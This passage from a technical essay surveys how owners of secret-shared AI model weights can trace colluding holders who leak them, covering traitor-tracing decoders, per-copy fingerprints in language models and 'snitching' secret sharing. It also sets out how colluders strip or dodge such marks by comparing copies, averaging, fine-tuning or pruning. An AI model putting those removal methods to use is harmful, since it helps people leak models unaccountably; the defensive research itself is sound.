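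As with reconstruction boxes, a seller can restrict the decoder to one customer's combination. If holder 2's decoder accepts only the pair 4 and 5, the investigator can clear those two but cannot tell which of holders 1, 2 and 3 built it. Boneh and colleagues exclude decoders that work for only a few specific combinations.

For large groups with exact decoders, they offer *confirmation* instead of tracing. Someone who suspects a specific coalition can prove its guilt by supplying partial decryptions from all the holders. The verifier checks that the decoder works with contributions from the supposedly innocent holders, and that it fails when a suspect's contribution replaces one of theirs.

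The second check prevents framing. Suppose there are six holders with a threshold of four, and holders 1, 3 and 5 build a decoder that is built to require two contributions, although one would be enough. They then accuse 1 and 4. The decoder works with contributions from 2 and 3 and with those from 5 and 6, as it would if 1 and 4 were guilty. But when the verifier replaces 3's contribution with 1's, the decoder still works, because it already contains 3's share. The verifier therefore rejects the accusation.

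### Buyers who are holders themselves

The definitions so far assume that the buyer is an outsider. In a group that shares a model, the most likely buyer may be another holder, who needs only t − 1 accomplices to reach the threshold. Bormet, Faust and Othman (2026) show that existing threshold tracing techniques are inherently vulnerable when sellers supply a decoder to an insider. Part of the difficulty is presumably that tracing only one participant may identify the buyer but not the sellers. They instead trace several traitors at once, using ciphertexts that grow more slowly than the number of holders.

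Normal operation can also help the colluders. In many systems, holders publish their partial decryptions whenever they decrypt something officially. *Threshold Traitor Tracing with Partial-Insider Resilience* (Bormet and Othman, 2026) notes that colluders can use these when they build a decoder, either to evade tracing or to frame honest holders. The original definition doesn't account for this information. Holders of a split key could reduce the risk by keeping their partial decryptions confidential, but this would make the record less public.

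### Selling decryptions instead of a decoder

All these traces work only if the decoder has no memory. *Towards Black-Box Accountable Authority IBE with Short Ciphertexts and Private Keys* (2008) makes the same assumption for a related form of encryption.

Colluders can evade tracing by keeping the program and running an *anonymous decryption service*, where they can watch for tests. In the small example above, holders 1 and 2 got the key 16 instead of 18 when the right half was false, so the message would have come out as nonsense. Colluders who see this once can shut down the service for good, long before the investigator has covered thousands of positions. Boneh and colleagues accept that this defeats their method, but say that more complex tracing strategies may apply.

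They reply that buyers may distrust a service whose operators read each message first. This objection is weak when the key decrypts a file of model weights, because the colluders can use the key themselves and still sell it to a customer. The customer also needs to decrypt only one genuine ciphertext, and can leave before an investigator sends any tests.

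## Why rebuilt weights name nobody, and what marked copies could add

An investigator can trace a decoder because the holders who built it have different keys. But the weights file it decrypts is the same for everybody. If three of five holders decrypt the file themselves, or rebuild it from shares, and put it online, the investigator has only a copy of the model to examine.

### The argument in two premises

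The argument that nobody can trace such a copy has two premises:

1. Every quorum rebuilds the same secret.
2. The colluders can throw away everything else, including their shares, their messages and any logs.

The first premise is part of the purpose of secret sharing, and the second holds whenever the colluders work on a machine that nobody else can watch.

If both premises are true, the published file was equally likely to turn out as it did whichever quorum produced it. Suppose A, B and C had argued for publishing the model, so an investigator thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that they are behind a leak. By Bayes' rule, the file could change this figure only if A, B and C were more or less likely than other groups to produce exactly that file. They aren't, so it stays at 40 per cent. An investigator with no prior suspicions can do no better than accuse a holder at random, which will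 be right six times in ten because each holder belongs to six of the ten possible groups.

More computing power would not change this. Traceable shares wouldn't either, because the colluders don't publish any shares. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that if a whole quorum pools its shares, it can rebuild the secret without a collector, and traceable secret sharing "becomes meaningless".

The argument covers only what colluders cannot avoid revealing. They might still identify themselves by uploading the file from a known account, but no cryptographic scheme can rely on that.

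A scheme that does better has to make one of the premises false. Snitching targets the second, and marked copies target the first.

### A different model for every quorum

A decryption key with one wrong bit is useless, but a language model works about as well after small changes to its weights. The owner can therefore make several slightly different versions of a model and give each quorum its own.

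Five holders with a threshold of three can form ten quorums, so the owner makes ten marked versions of the weights, one for each quorum. The owner splits each version into three shares, one for each member of its quorum, so that only all three together can rebuild it. Each holder belongs to six quorums and so stores six shares. If version ABC appears online and the owner is honest, A, B and C must all have contributed to rebuilding it at some point. A fingerprinting code for individual holders would guarantee identifying only one of them.

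For a model of one terabyte, each holder would need six terabytes of storage instead of one, which any organisation that can run such a model could afford. But the numbers grow quickly with the size of the group:

| Holders | Threshold | Versions | Shares per holder | Versions that all but one holder can rebuild | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 22,400 |
| 7 | 4 | 35 | 20 | 15 | 315,000 |
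| 10 | 6 | 210 | 126 | 84 | 9.9 million |
| 15 | 8 | 6,435 | 3,432 | 3,003 | 12.6 billion |

(The last column uses Tardos's formula for fingerprinting codes, with a one in a million chance of accusing a given innocent quorum.)

The owner could save storage by making the versions differ in only one part of the model, say a tenth of the weights. The owner would share the other nine tenths once, in the ordinary way, and the marked tenth in ten versions. Each holder would then store 0.9 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.5 times the size of the model. But the colluders would know which part has the marks and could concentrate on retraining it.

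### What four colluders learn by comparing

Three colluders can rebuild only one version, so they have nothing to compare it with. If D joins A, B and C, the four can rebuild the versions for ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD.

Suppose the owner marked the versions in the simplest way, with ten secret places in the weights, one for each version. Every version has a 1 in its own place and a 0 in the other nine. The four colluders compare their versions and find four places where one version has a 1 and the other three have a 0. They write a 0 in all four places. The other six places already contain a 0 in all four versions, so the result has no marks, and publishing it implicates nobody.

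A fingerprinting code prevents this because many of its marks are the same in several versions, so the colluders can't find them by comparing those versions. The code needs 22,400 positions here, a tiny fraction of a model with billions of weights. It identifies at least one of the colluders' four versions, and therefore three of the four colluders. The fourth may escape. For instance, the group could publish version ABC unchanged, which would clear D, but A, B and C would be unlikely to agree to that. If all five holders collude, they have all ten versions, and no innocent holder can be accused because all five are guilty.

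The marking assumption is less likely to hold for model weights than for decryption keys. Colluders who can't find a mark can still try to destroy it by changing all the weights slightly, through further training or rounding. So the marks must survive any change that leaves the model useful.

### Marks that identify a customer

AI companies that hand out weights have a similar problem. Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days. When a model from the French company Mistral leaked, the company blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of its early access customers".

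Many methods for marking a model prove only who owns it. *EverTracer* (2025), for example, detects stolen models by testing whether they have memorised certain texts. Identifying the customer who leaked a copy requires a different mark in each copy, and until recently that usually meant training each copy separately.

Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, avoid the separate training. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router sends each fragment of text to a few of many sub-networks, the experts. The marks influence the router's choices as follows:

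1. The owner gives each customer a codeword with 16 positions and four possible symbols at each position. That allows about 4.3 billion codewords.
2. For each position, the owner invents a secret trigger, a string of characters that users are unlikely to type.
3. The owner trains 64 *adapters*, one for every symbol at every position. An adapter is a small set of changes to the weights. When a prompt starts with the right trigger, the adapter makes the router choose a particular expert.
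4. To make a customer's copy, the owner adds the 16 adapters that spell out the customer's codeword.

An investigator who has the file can enter the triggers and watch which experts the router chooses. They can also subtract the original weights from the suspicious ones and work out which adapters remain.

Liu and colleagues tried this on five models with 6.9 to 30.5 billion parameters. They read every codeword correctly in 50 copies of each model, and in another test they identified every customer in groups of up to 10,000. For the two models they timed, training the adapters took one to two hours on a single processor. Making a copy then took 0.6 seconds for the smaller model and 3.2 seconds for the larger.

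The marked copies kept an average of 96.9 per cent of the originals' accuracy on four tests, but one model's score in reading comprehension fell from 45.7 to 38.3 per cent. The owner of an expensive model might find such a loss hard to accept. The largest model tested takes up about 61 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the results give little direct evidence about a model of a terabyte or more.

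In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) speed up the marking in another way. They train a second network that takes a description of the mark, such as a trigger and the user ID it should produce, and outputs the necessary weight changes in one step. They tested it with 300 marks on models of up to seven billion parameters.

### Marks that show in the answers

Marks can also help when colluders keep the file and sell only the model's answers. Liu and colleagues posed as customers who could see only the model's text. With 128 questions per copy, they recovered the complete codeword in 234 of 240 cases.

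However, their triggers are rare strings such as "@@#!", which a suspicious operator could filter out. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) uses ordinary English sentences instead. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues train the model to continue each sentence with a plausible but unusual word. These sentences are hard to tell from real queries, unlike the false ciphertexts used to test decoders. The owner needs many of them because each may work only once. The owner might have to reveal a sentence to prove the case, and every operator can then block it. Nasery and colleagues added 24,576 such sentences to an eight-billion-parameter model without significantly reducing its quality.

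### How well the marks resist collusion

Liu and colleagues had colluders average the weights of their copies. Suppose that at some position, two of the four versions in the earlier example have the symbol 0, one has 2 and one has 3. The averaged model contains the adapter for 0 at half strength and the adapters for 2 and 3 at quarter strength each. The investigator can measure these fractions and look for a group of customers whose codewords would produce them.

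The results depended on the length of the code and the number of customers:

| Code | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 5 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 20 / 30 | 8 / 8 | 5 / 5 |
| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 64 / 100 | 50 / 64 | 20 / 20 |

The first number in each cell is the size of the largest group of colluders in which the investigator named every member in every trial. The second is the size of the largest group in which the investigator always named at least one. With the shortest code and 10,000 customers, even two colluders could escape, because the investigator accuses nobody when too many pairs of customers would produce the same fractions.

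Ten versions split among five holders should be an easier case than 100 customers. If four holders average all their versions, there are only five possible groups, one for each holder who might be innocent. But averaging is the only form of collusion in this test. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists several others, including pasting together parts of different copies and taking the median or the largest of the corresponding weights.

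*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that with existing methods for image generators, several attackers can easily combine their copies into a model whose mark does not reliably match any of theirs. It proposes a defence and tests it against averaging and more complicated mixtures. *BlackCATT* (2026), which concerns models that many participants train together, likewise finds that putting a different mark in each copy isn't enough. Its method simulates collusion during training, and its tests include colluders who pick layers at random from their copies.

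Guo and colleagues try to stop colluders from finding the marks. They mark some rows of the table that converts text fragments into numbers, and add noise to other rows so that a difference between two copies no longer reveals a mark. They report that the method resists collusion on three models with two to eight billion parameters.

Colluders who sell answers can put each question to all their copies and compare the replies, without combining the weights. Nasery and colleagues tested groups of three who gave the most common reply, gave the least common one, or refused to answer whenever the copies disagreed. To catch them, the owner puts each secret sentence into a random selection of copies, so that any three copies have some sentences in common. With 2,048 copies, the owner nearly always identified at least one colluder once there were more than 2,048 sentences in total, or about 500 per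 copy.

The number of sentences needed rises steeply with the size of the colluding group. For four colluding versions out of ten and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the constants in Nasery and colleagues' proof require about 500,000 sentences, with some 62,000 in each version, more than twice as many as they managed to insert. The proof probably overestimates the number needed, since for three colluders it requires about 16 times as many sentences as were enough in the experiment. It also assumes that when all the group's copies give the same reply, the group gives that reply too.

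### Fine-tuning, rounding and pruning

Even three colluders with a single version can try to damage its marks. Liu and colleagues report these results:

- **Fine-tuning:** After 300 further training steps, the investigator still read at least 98 per cent of the symbols from the router's choices.
- **Quantization:** Rounding the weights to fewer bits makes a model smaller. At three bits per weight, a common rounding method left every symbol readable. At two bits, most of the models were ruined.
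- **Pruning:** Deleting the least-used quarter of the experts hardly hurt the models, but the router's choices then revealed only 69 to 77 per cent of the symbols. The adapters were still in the weights, and an investigator with the file could read all of them.

The pruning result matters most when colluders sell only the model's answers, because the investigator then has no file to search for the adapters.

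The fine-tuning test was small, with two examples per step and 600 in total. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't afford large-scale retraining, which is reasonable for a small firm trying to save on licence fees but a poor assumption for governments or AI companies that jointly own a model. Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned more heavily, with two passes through a standard set of instructions. When the model held 1,024 secret sentences, 77 per cent survived, and when it held 8,192, more than 60 per cent did. Nasery and colleagues leave attacks that combine fine-tuning with collusion to future work, though four holders of a valuable model would surely try both.

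*BlackCATT* points out that, with its own method, the colluders can't reliably estimate how likely they are to be caught. Without the owner's secret triggers, they can't check whether the marks are gone.

All these methods mark complete copies that an owner gives to customers, and apparently no one has published a test of them on secret-shared weights. This gap is minor if the holders only store the weights, because splitting a file into shares and rebuilding it returns every bit unchanged. A mark that survives in an ordinary copy will therefore survive in a rebuilt one. But if the holders use MPC to run the model on their shares, they may replace some of its operations with approximations, and the marks in its answers might not survive.

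### An owner who makes the marks can frame a holder

In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the owner keeps the original model, the adapters, the triggers and the list of codewords. The owner could therefore assemble version ABC in seconds, upload it anonymously and accuse A, B and C. Nothing in the file would distinguish it from a real leak by those three. The network in *Prompt2Fingerprint* can write any user ID into a model, and in Guo and colleagues' scheme the owner generates and stores every customer's key. None of these methods offers non-imputability against the owner. That may be tolerable for a company that wants to stop doing business with a careless customer, but not if one of five rival states trained the model and made the ten versions.

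Goyal and colleagues dealt with dishonest owners by giving each holder a string that the owner never sees. The same idea might work for marks if the owner and the holders added them in a joint computation that outputs only shares, so that the owner never has a marked copy of the model. But the 2021 scheme accepts only an exact match as evidence, and a mark recovered from a model that colluders have fine-tuned contains errors. The scheme would need error correction, and the joint computation would have to process the marked part of the model ten times.

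The owner would also keep the unmarked original. If an unmarked copy appeared online, the holders could blame the owner, and the owner could reply that four of them had removed the marks.

Even a genuine mark shows only which version leaked. As with a signed release, the copy may have come from an evaluator who received it legitimately. To avoid blaming A, B and C for such a leak, the owner would have to prepare separately marked versions for official use, and the holders would have to record who received each one.

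## Secret sharing that lets colluders denounce each other

Rebuilt weights don't identify who rebuilt them, partly because the colluders can destroy everything else they produced. Snitching is an attempt to prevent this. The owner shares the secret so that at least one colluder must learn proof of another's guilt, which they can take to a judge. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) gave the first definition and construction. It compares the colluders' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, since each has to worry that another will talk.

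A colluder supplies the evidence, so an investigator doesn't need a box, a decoder or a marked copy. Under certain assumptions, this evidence exists even if the colluders use secure multiparty computation (MPC).

### Evidence that colluders can leave out

Suppose organisations A and B each hold one of the two shares of a secret, and both shares are needed to rebuild it. B can't prove that A colluded by revealing A's share, because the secret's owner also knows that share and could help B frame A.

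The owner could sign every share so that the judge can recognise genuine ones. But the owner could still frame A, and A could remove the signature before sending the share to B.

A could instead attach a private random string, like the private numbers in Baghery and colleagues' scheme. That prevents framing, but A can leave the string out, and B can still rebuild the secret without it.

Even if a designer could make such a string inseparable from the share, A and B could use MPC to rebuild the secret without showing each other anything usable as evidence. Snitching therefore requires reconstruction to be too slow to carry out in MPC.

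### A search that needs both shares

Dziembowski and colleagues use a hash function, H, and assume that MPC can feasibly compute a few hashes but not a huge number. An ordinary computer can evaluate H very quickly, but MPC is far slower because common hash functions have no algebraic structure that a protocol could exploit.

In their introductory version, the owner does the following:

1. The owner draws two long random strings, X_A and X_B, and gives one to each holder. Combining them bit by bit, with a 1 wherever they differ, gives a third string, X. Cryptographers write this as X = X_A ⊕ X_B.
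2. The owner draws a short random string, Y, and gives it to nobody.
3. The owner sends the judge Z = H(X‖Y), the hash of X followed by Y. The judge's records are public.
4. The owner sends both holders C = G(X‖Y) ⊕ S. Here S is the secret, and G uses H to stretch its input into a random-looking string as long as S.

If X_A is 0110 and X_B is 1011, then X is 1101. A machine that has X can hash 1101000, 1101001 and so on until the result equals Z. If Y is 101, the sixth attempt succeeds. The machine then computes G(1101101) and combines it with C to get the secret. In practice, X might have 128 bits and Y might have 30, so the search would take about half a billion attempts on average.

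A single machine that has X can make all these attempts at full speed. But if A and B want to hide their strings from each other, they have to make every attempt in MPC, because every attempt contains X. So if they want the secret soon, one of them has to learn X.

Suppose A sends its string to B, and B does the search. B then has both X and Y, which no one could have found if A had kept its string secret. B can send them to the judge, who can check them against Z with a single hash. A has no such proof against B unless B shares the result, so A takes the greater risk.

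### Keeping the owner from framing a holder

In this version, the owner knows X and Y from the start and could denounce either holder. So in the final scheme, each holder draws its own string, the owner contributes Y, and the three compute Z in MPC. The owner doesn't know X, and B can't help the owner find it, because A's string makes X completely random to both of them.

The owner can no longer use X to encrypt the secret, and Y alone is short enough to guess. The parties therefore repeat the procedure, say 128 times, with new strings each time. The owner takes the first bit of each of the 128 Ys, hashes these bits into a key and encrypts the secret with that key. Finding all the bits takes 128 searches.

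The repetition also protects against lucky guesses. In a single search, the colluders might find the right Y after a few attempts in MPC and get the secret without leaving any proof. Dziembowski and colleagues make each Y long enough that the colluders can try at most one sixteenth of all the candidates in MPC. To find even three quarters of the 128 Ys within that limit, they would need to find at least half of the 128, each in the first quarter of its own search. The chance of that is less than one in eight million.

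B may be able to denounce A before finishing a search. The owner knows every Y, so once B has put together one of the 128 Xs and used it in a hash, the owner can add the matching Y and complete the proof.

The basic scheme doesn't check what the holders contribute to an approved reconstruction. If A supplies a false string, the search runs through every candidate and fails, and the others can't tell who lied. Dziembowski and colleagues suggest fixing this with signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, but leave the details to future work.

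### Competing adversaries and a judge

Security proofs usually treat all colluders as a single adversary who knows everything any of them knows, so this adversary has nobody to denounce. Dziembowski and colleagues instead assume several competing adversaries, each controlling fewer than t holders. The adversaries can talk to each other and run MPC protocols, but each keeps its own records.

Each adversary can compute as many *fast* hashes as it likes on its own machines. Together, they can compute at most σ *slow* hashes in MPC once the sharing begins. Slow hashes computed earlier don't count towards σ, because the holders haven't drawn their strings by then.

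The main guarantee, *punishability*, is that some colluder can prove another's guilt with at least a certain probability. Apart from a negligible error, that probability is no smaller than the colluders' advantage in telling which of two secrets the owner has shared. If a group rebuilds the secret one time in ten and otherwise behaves honestly, a proof becomes available about one time in ten. The guarantee also covers colluders who learn only part of the secret. *Unframability*, the counterpart of non-imputability, holds even if the owner and all the other holders conspire against an honest one.

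Punishability guarantees that some colluder will have a proof, but not that any particular one will. Five colluders could draw lots and send all their strings to the winner. The winner can then always denounce the others, but each colluder has only a one in five chance of winning. If they always choose the same leader, an undercover agent among the other four will never get any evidence. Dziembowski and colleagues therefore compare their snitch to a criminal who becomes a crown witness.

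The judge could be a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. Each holder pays a deposit before the owner shares the secret. If a valid proof arrives before reconstruction becomes legal, the contract confiscates the accused holder's deposit. A public noticeboard would also work, since anyone can check a proof, but the only penalty would be a loss of reputation.

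The judge has to know when a reconstruction has been approved. After an approved reconstruction, whoever did the search has the same strings a colluder would have, so the strings no longer prove collusion.

### Three holders out of five

The scheme extends easily to a larger group in which every holder must take part. X then combines everybody's strings, so a valid proof shows that all of them contributed. Extending the scheme to a threshold, such as any three out of five holders, is harder.

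The owner could split a key with Shamir's method and lock each holder's share behind a two-holder search with every other holder. But suppose A and B trust each other, and so do C and D. Each pair can search without fear of betrayal, which gives all four their ordinary Shamir shares. Any three can then combine these shares in MPC without hashing.

Dziembowski and colleagues add a second layer. The owner splits the key into five shares and splits each share again into five pieces, with a threshold of three at both levels. Unlocking each piece takes a search that needs the strings of two particular holders. Holder A needs three pieces to recover its share. If A and B trust each other, they can safely unlock two, A's own and the one that needs B's string, but they need another holder to unlock the third. The colluders need three shares, so they have to do at least three searches with a holder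 who might denounce them.

When the owner shares the secret, this requires computing 25 sets of 128 hashes in MPC, or 3,200 in total. The secret can be very long because the searches protect only a short key. However, each proof concerns just two holders, so if A, B and C collude, a proof from a search by A and C does not implicate B.

### How long the protection lasts

Dziembowski and colleagues count hashes instead of measuring time. To get an idea of the times involved, assume that colluders can compute 1,000 hashes per second in one MPC session, and that an ordinary machine can compute a billion. These speeds are illustrative, not measured. With two holders and 128 searches, the scheme's formulas give these results:

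| Time the colluders have | MPC sessions at once | Length of each Y | Time for a legal reconstruction on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 hours | 1 | 24 bits | about 1 second |
| 8.7 years | 1 | 35 bits | about 37 minutes |
| 8.7 years | 1,024 | 45 bits | about 26 days |

A legal reconstruction takes about eight times as many hashes as the colluders can compute in MPC, whatever the period. With a threshold of three out of five, it takes about 24 times as many. In the last row, the holders could also finish in 37 minutes by using 1,024 machines.

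The result depends heavily on how much slower MPC really is. If colluders could compute 100,000 hashes per second in MPC, the protection in the first row would last only 22 minutes.

Still, this is easier to plan for than a *time-lock puzzle*, which anyone can solve after a certain amount of computation, and sooner with a faster computer. With snitching, a faster computer helps colluders only if it also speeds up MPC.

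The 2025 follow-up, *strong secret sharing with snitching*, may widen the gap. According to IACR, honest parties no longer have to compute any hashes in MPC. The owner can therefore choose a hash function that is exceptionally slow in MPC. In the 2024 scheme, such a function would also have slowed the sharing.

### Colluders who insure each other

The strong version also lets colluders use a trusted third party, such as a smart contract of their own. The contract could provide insurance. If A hesitates to send its strings because B might denounce it, B could pay money into the contract, which would compensate A if the judge confiscated A's deposit.

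Suppose the deposit is €1 million and the judge pays €300,000 to whoever supplies a proof. If B puts €500,000 into the insurance contract, denouncing A would cost B €200,000 overall. B therefore has a reason to keep quiet, and A can rely on that.

Insurance becomes risky for B if A can denounce itself. In the 2024 scheme A can't, because it never sees B's strings. But a scheme could let every holder produce a valid proof against itself. A could then send the proof anonymously and collect both the reward and the insurance. This ability wouldn't help anyone frame an innocent holder, as long as only that holder knows the information needed for the proof.

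With the amounts above, A would lose €1 million and receive €800,000, so it has no reason to denounce itself. If the reward were €600,000, B would have to offer at least €600,000 of insurance to make its silence credible. A could then denounce itself, lose €1 million and receive €1.2 million, so B would be foolish to offer such a contract.

In general, the insurance must be at least as large as the reward and no larger than the deposit minus the reward, which is impossible if the reward is more than half the deposit. The proofs must also look alike, because otherwise the insurance contract could withhold payment when A has denounced itself.

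### Forcing somebody to know

Snitching grew out of a more general idea in *Individual Cryptography* (Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej, 2023), which looks for tasks that a group can't complete in MPC within a given time. The paper calls an algorithm *individual* if, however a group implements it, one member always ends up knowing its secrets in full.

They used this idea to build a secret sharing scheme in which at least one colluder learns the whole secret. It has no judge and no protection for honest holders against false accusations. The 2024 scheme added both.

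Another tool from 2023 lets a party prove that a single machine holds all of a given piece of data. Kelkar and colleagues developed a very similar *proof of complete knowledge* at the same time, which also keeps the data secret. An owner could use such proofs to check that A knows its own string and hasn't, for example, locked it in a device shared with B. But the proof applies only to the moment when A gives it, so A could put the string into a shared device the next day.

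Chiang, David and colleagues, in *Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold) Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs*, apply the idea to threshold decryption. The sender picks a random input and puts it through a function that is hard to compute in MPC. The ciphertext has three parts:

- the message, encrypted with a key derived from the function's output
- the input, encrypted so that a quorum can decrypt it
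- a commitment to the input, the output and the message.

A quorum that wants the message has to decrypt the input and then compute the function, so at least one member learns the input. That member can then produce a *self-incriminating proof*, a zero-knowledge proof that its maker knows what is in the commitment and has one of the key shares.

The proof shows that somebody has decrypted the message, but it doesn't reveal whose share was used, so a judge wouldn't know whose deposit to confiscate. The owner of a shared model could use the proof as an alarm, but other holders might not believe it, because an owner who encrypted the weights already knows what is in the commitment and could presumably produce the same proof with the help of a single holder.

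If one party has the whole decryption key, it can delete any proof it produces. For this case, Chiang and colleagues designed a ciphertext that can be decrypted only with a later blockchain state that contains a signature for that particular decryption. The decrypting party has to publish the signature before it can read the message, so the evidence becomes public even if nobody reports the decryption. They say the method could be extended to a quorum, but with considerable overhead. For shared weights, it would have one advantage over snitching, which is that it doesn't depend on distrust among the colluders, but it needs a blockchain whose participants mostly follow the rules.

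### An enclave that does the hashing

A and B could also run the search in a hardware enclave, the sealed area of a processor described earlier. Both would check which program the enclave is running, then send it their strings over encrypted connections. The program would return only the secret and erase everything else. Neither organisation would learn X, so neither could denounce the other.

Individual cryptography is also meant to rule this out, but an enclave doesn't have the cryptographic overhead of MPC, so it can hash at roughly its processor's normal speed. Honest holders therefore need much faster hashing hardware if the search is to be slow in an enclave and quick elsewhere. IDEAS NCBR, a Polish research institute, reports that an average user would currently need a specialised tool such as a Bitcoin miner to use individual cryptography.

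Assume that a miner computes 100 trillion hashes per second and a server with an enclave computes 100 million. The miner is a million times faster, the same ratio as before. But if the colluders rent 1,000 such servers, the ratio drops to 1,000. Protecting a secret for 37 hours would then require a legal reconstruction that takes one miner about 18 minutes, and protecting it for 8.7 years would require one that takes about 25 days. Organisations that share a large AI model may well have thousands of suitable servers, and an enclave with its own hashing chips would lower the ratio further.

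The strong version can't remove this problem entirely. A smart contract is relatively harmless because it computes slowly and in public. But suppose a third party does the whole search in secret and returns only the secret S. B then knows only its own strings and S. The owner also knows S, so if B could convict A with this information, B and the owner could convict A even when A is innocent. A scheme that protects holders from a dishonest owner therefore can't guarantee that one colluder can prove another's guilt when they have access to a fast enclave that reveals only S.

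### Colluders who trust each other

All of this assumes that no t holders all trust each other completely. If three of the five organisations belong to close allies and the threshold is three, one of them can do the search and delete the evidence. Setting the threshold at four would force the allies to involve an outsider, but it would also let any two holders block legitimate use.

The allies have to trust everyone with access to the machine that did the search, as well as each other's leaders, because anyone with that access could copy the strings and take them to the judge. The allies can reduce this risk by using an isolated machine and a very small staff.

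Snitching is more promising against holders who sell to a stranger. If Trudy collects their strings and does the search herself, she gets evidence against the sellers, which she could use to claim a reward or to blackmail them. The sellers might ask one of themselves to do the search instead, but then the others would have to trust that holder.

### Secrets that must last for years

Dziembowski and colleagues mostly propose uses that need secrecy for only a short time. Examples include blockchain transactions that stay secret until the network accepts them, sealed auction bids, votes and embargoed documents, all of which eventually become public. A model's owners, however, may want to keep its weights secret for many years, or permanently.

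The owner has to estimate in advance how many hashes the colluders could compute in MPC over that period. If their speed doubled every two years, they could compute about nine times as many in ten years as they could at today's speed. The owner can allow for this by making each Y three or four bits longer. But a much better protocol for hashing in MPC could make the estimate far too low.

Issuing new strings every year doesn't help much. A and B can keep their old strings and the old ciphertext, and continue the search in MPC for as long as the secret is worth having. The judge also has to keep accepting proofs from earlier sharings, and the holders have to leave their deposits in place for as long as a denunciation is meant to cost them money.

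Each legal reconstruction makes the snitching scheme harder to apply, because the holders need new strings afterwards and whoever rebuilt the weights may have kept a copy. It would help if the holders could use the model without rebuilding it, but their strings are only inputs to a search and contain no part of the model to compute on.

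## Storing weights: sharing the parameters or sharing a key

The snitching scheme splits only a short key and keeps the secret in an encrypted file. An owner could store a model's weights this way under most of the other schemes too. The alternative is to share the parameters themselves, so that each holder keeps a share of every weight. Sharing a key takes almost no storage, but colluders then have much less to smuggle out.

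### Shares of every parameter

At least one vendor sells the first design. The documentation of private.me shows a program that cuts a weight file into one-megabyte chunks and splits them among three storage nodes, any two of which can restore the file. Its marketing material proposes that banks divide fraud-detection models among three cloud providers, and that hospitals spread diagnostic models over their own data centres and two commercial clouds. These sources show that the product is on offer, but not that anyone uses it. In the bank example, a single bank owns the model and hires all three providers, mainly so that a breach at one exposes nothing. Two colluding providers could still rebuild the weights. The product checks that nobody has altered the restored file, but this check would not identify the colluders.

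Tracing them would take longer shares. Consider a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, which takes up 2 terabytes (TB). The sizes below are illustrative arithmetic from the published formulas, with λ = 128 and five holders:

| Scheme | One holder's share of the parameters | One holder's share of a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Shamir sharing | 2 TB | 16 bytes |
| Shamir-based traceable scheme from 2024 | 4 TB | 32 bytes |
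| Traceable scheme from 2021 | 512 TB | 4 kilobytes |
| 2021 version for holders who pool their shares | 1,536 TB | 12 kilobytes |

Any organisation that can run such a model can store 4 TB. The two versions of Baghery and colleagues' scheme would need 4 TB and 6 TB. The 4 TB version lets anyone test guesses about what a block contains, so if the owner had started from an openly published model, outsiders could tell which blocks were unchanged.

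The 2021 scheme by Goyal and colleagues is far less practical. It uses two 128-bit strings for each bit of a block, and the version for holders who pool their shares replaces one of the two with n strings, where n is the number of holders. With five holders, that makes six strings per bit.

The owner's work grows as well. The file contains 125 billion blocks of 16 bytes, and each block requires 128 secret strings per holder, so each holder needs 16 trillion strings. The owner has to keep a one-way image of each string, which takes at least 256 TB per holder. Even if the two-party computation produced a million strings per second, generating them would take about six months per holder.

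With the 2024 scheme, by contrast, the owner might be able to avoid the doubling. The 4 TB figure assumes a new hidden point for every block, which would also give the investigator's list 625 billion entries, or 20 TB at 32 bytes each. If each holder instead had one point for the whole file, its share would be only 16 bytes longer than a Shamir share, and the list would have five entries. But the definition Hoffmann gives covers a single secret, so this shortcut would need its own security proof.

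### What one traced block proves

The choice of points also affects what a trace proves. Suppose an investigator traces a box to organisation A by testing one block, which contains eight of the trillion parameters. If A has a separate point for every block, the trace proves only that A leaked its share of that block. If A has a single point for all blocks, the trace proves that A leaked something but not which block, because the same point would appear whichever one A had sold.

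The investigator can't test all 125 billion blocks, but a random sample is enough. If A's share turns up in 600 of 1,000 blocks chosen at random, A has leaked about 60 per cent of its shares, give or take three percentage points. To convince a judge, the investigator would have to show that the choice was random, for instance by basing it on a public lottery draw. The method works only if A has a separate point for each block, because with a single point, anyone who has learned it from one block and has three other holders' shares can calculate A's share of every other block.

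Goyal and colleagues suggest cutting long secrets into blocks and state that their scheme remains traceable when an owner runs it on many blocks in parallel. Having many blocks could even make a conviction more likely. In the earlier example with a weak program, the guaranteed chance of convicting a seller was about 11 per cent. If the collector handled 40 blocks separately and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one conviction would be above 99 per cent. But a collector can make the outcomes depend on each other by writing a program that works only when it receives the submissions for all the blocks together.

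### What sellers gain by leaking only a part

Five holders with a threshold of three can leak the entire model without any of them selling its entire share. The buyer needs three shares of each block, so if the holders take turns, each supplies shares for only 60 per cent of the blocks. All five can then claim that they never gave away a complete share, and each holder's penalty would fall by 40 per cent if it were proportional to the amount leaked. A contract could prevent this by imposing the full penalty for leaking even a single block.

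The buyer may not need the whole model either. Martic and colleagues call the task of restoring a model from some of its parameters *model completion*, and measure its difficulty by the amount of training required. A buyer who can do some training could therefore accept an incomplete file, which exposes the sellers to fewer tests.

Sellers can also leave out part of every weight. A box could rebuild each block internally and return weights rounded from 16 bits to eight or four, which often reduces a model's quality only slightly. Like the box that returned all but 20 bits of a key, this one falls outside the 2024 guarantee, though the 2021 definition covers it. The buyer doesn't even have to search for the missing bits, because the rounded weights work as they are.

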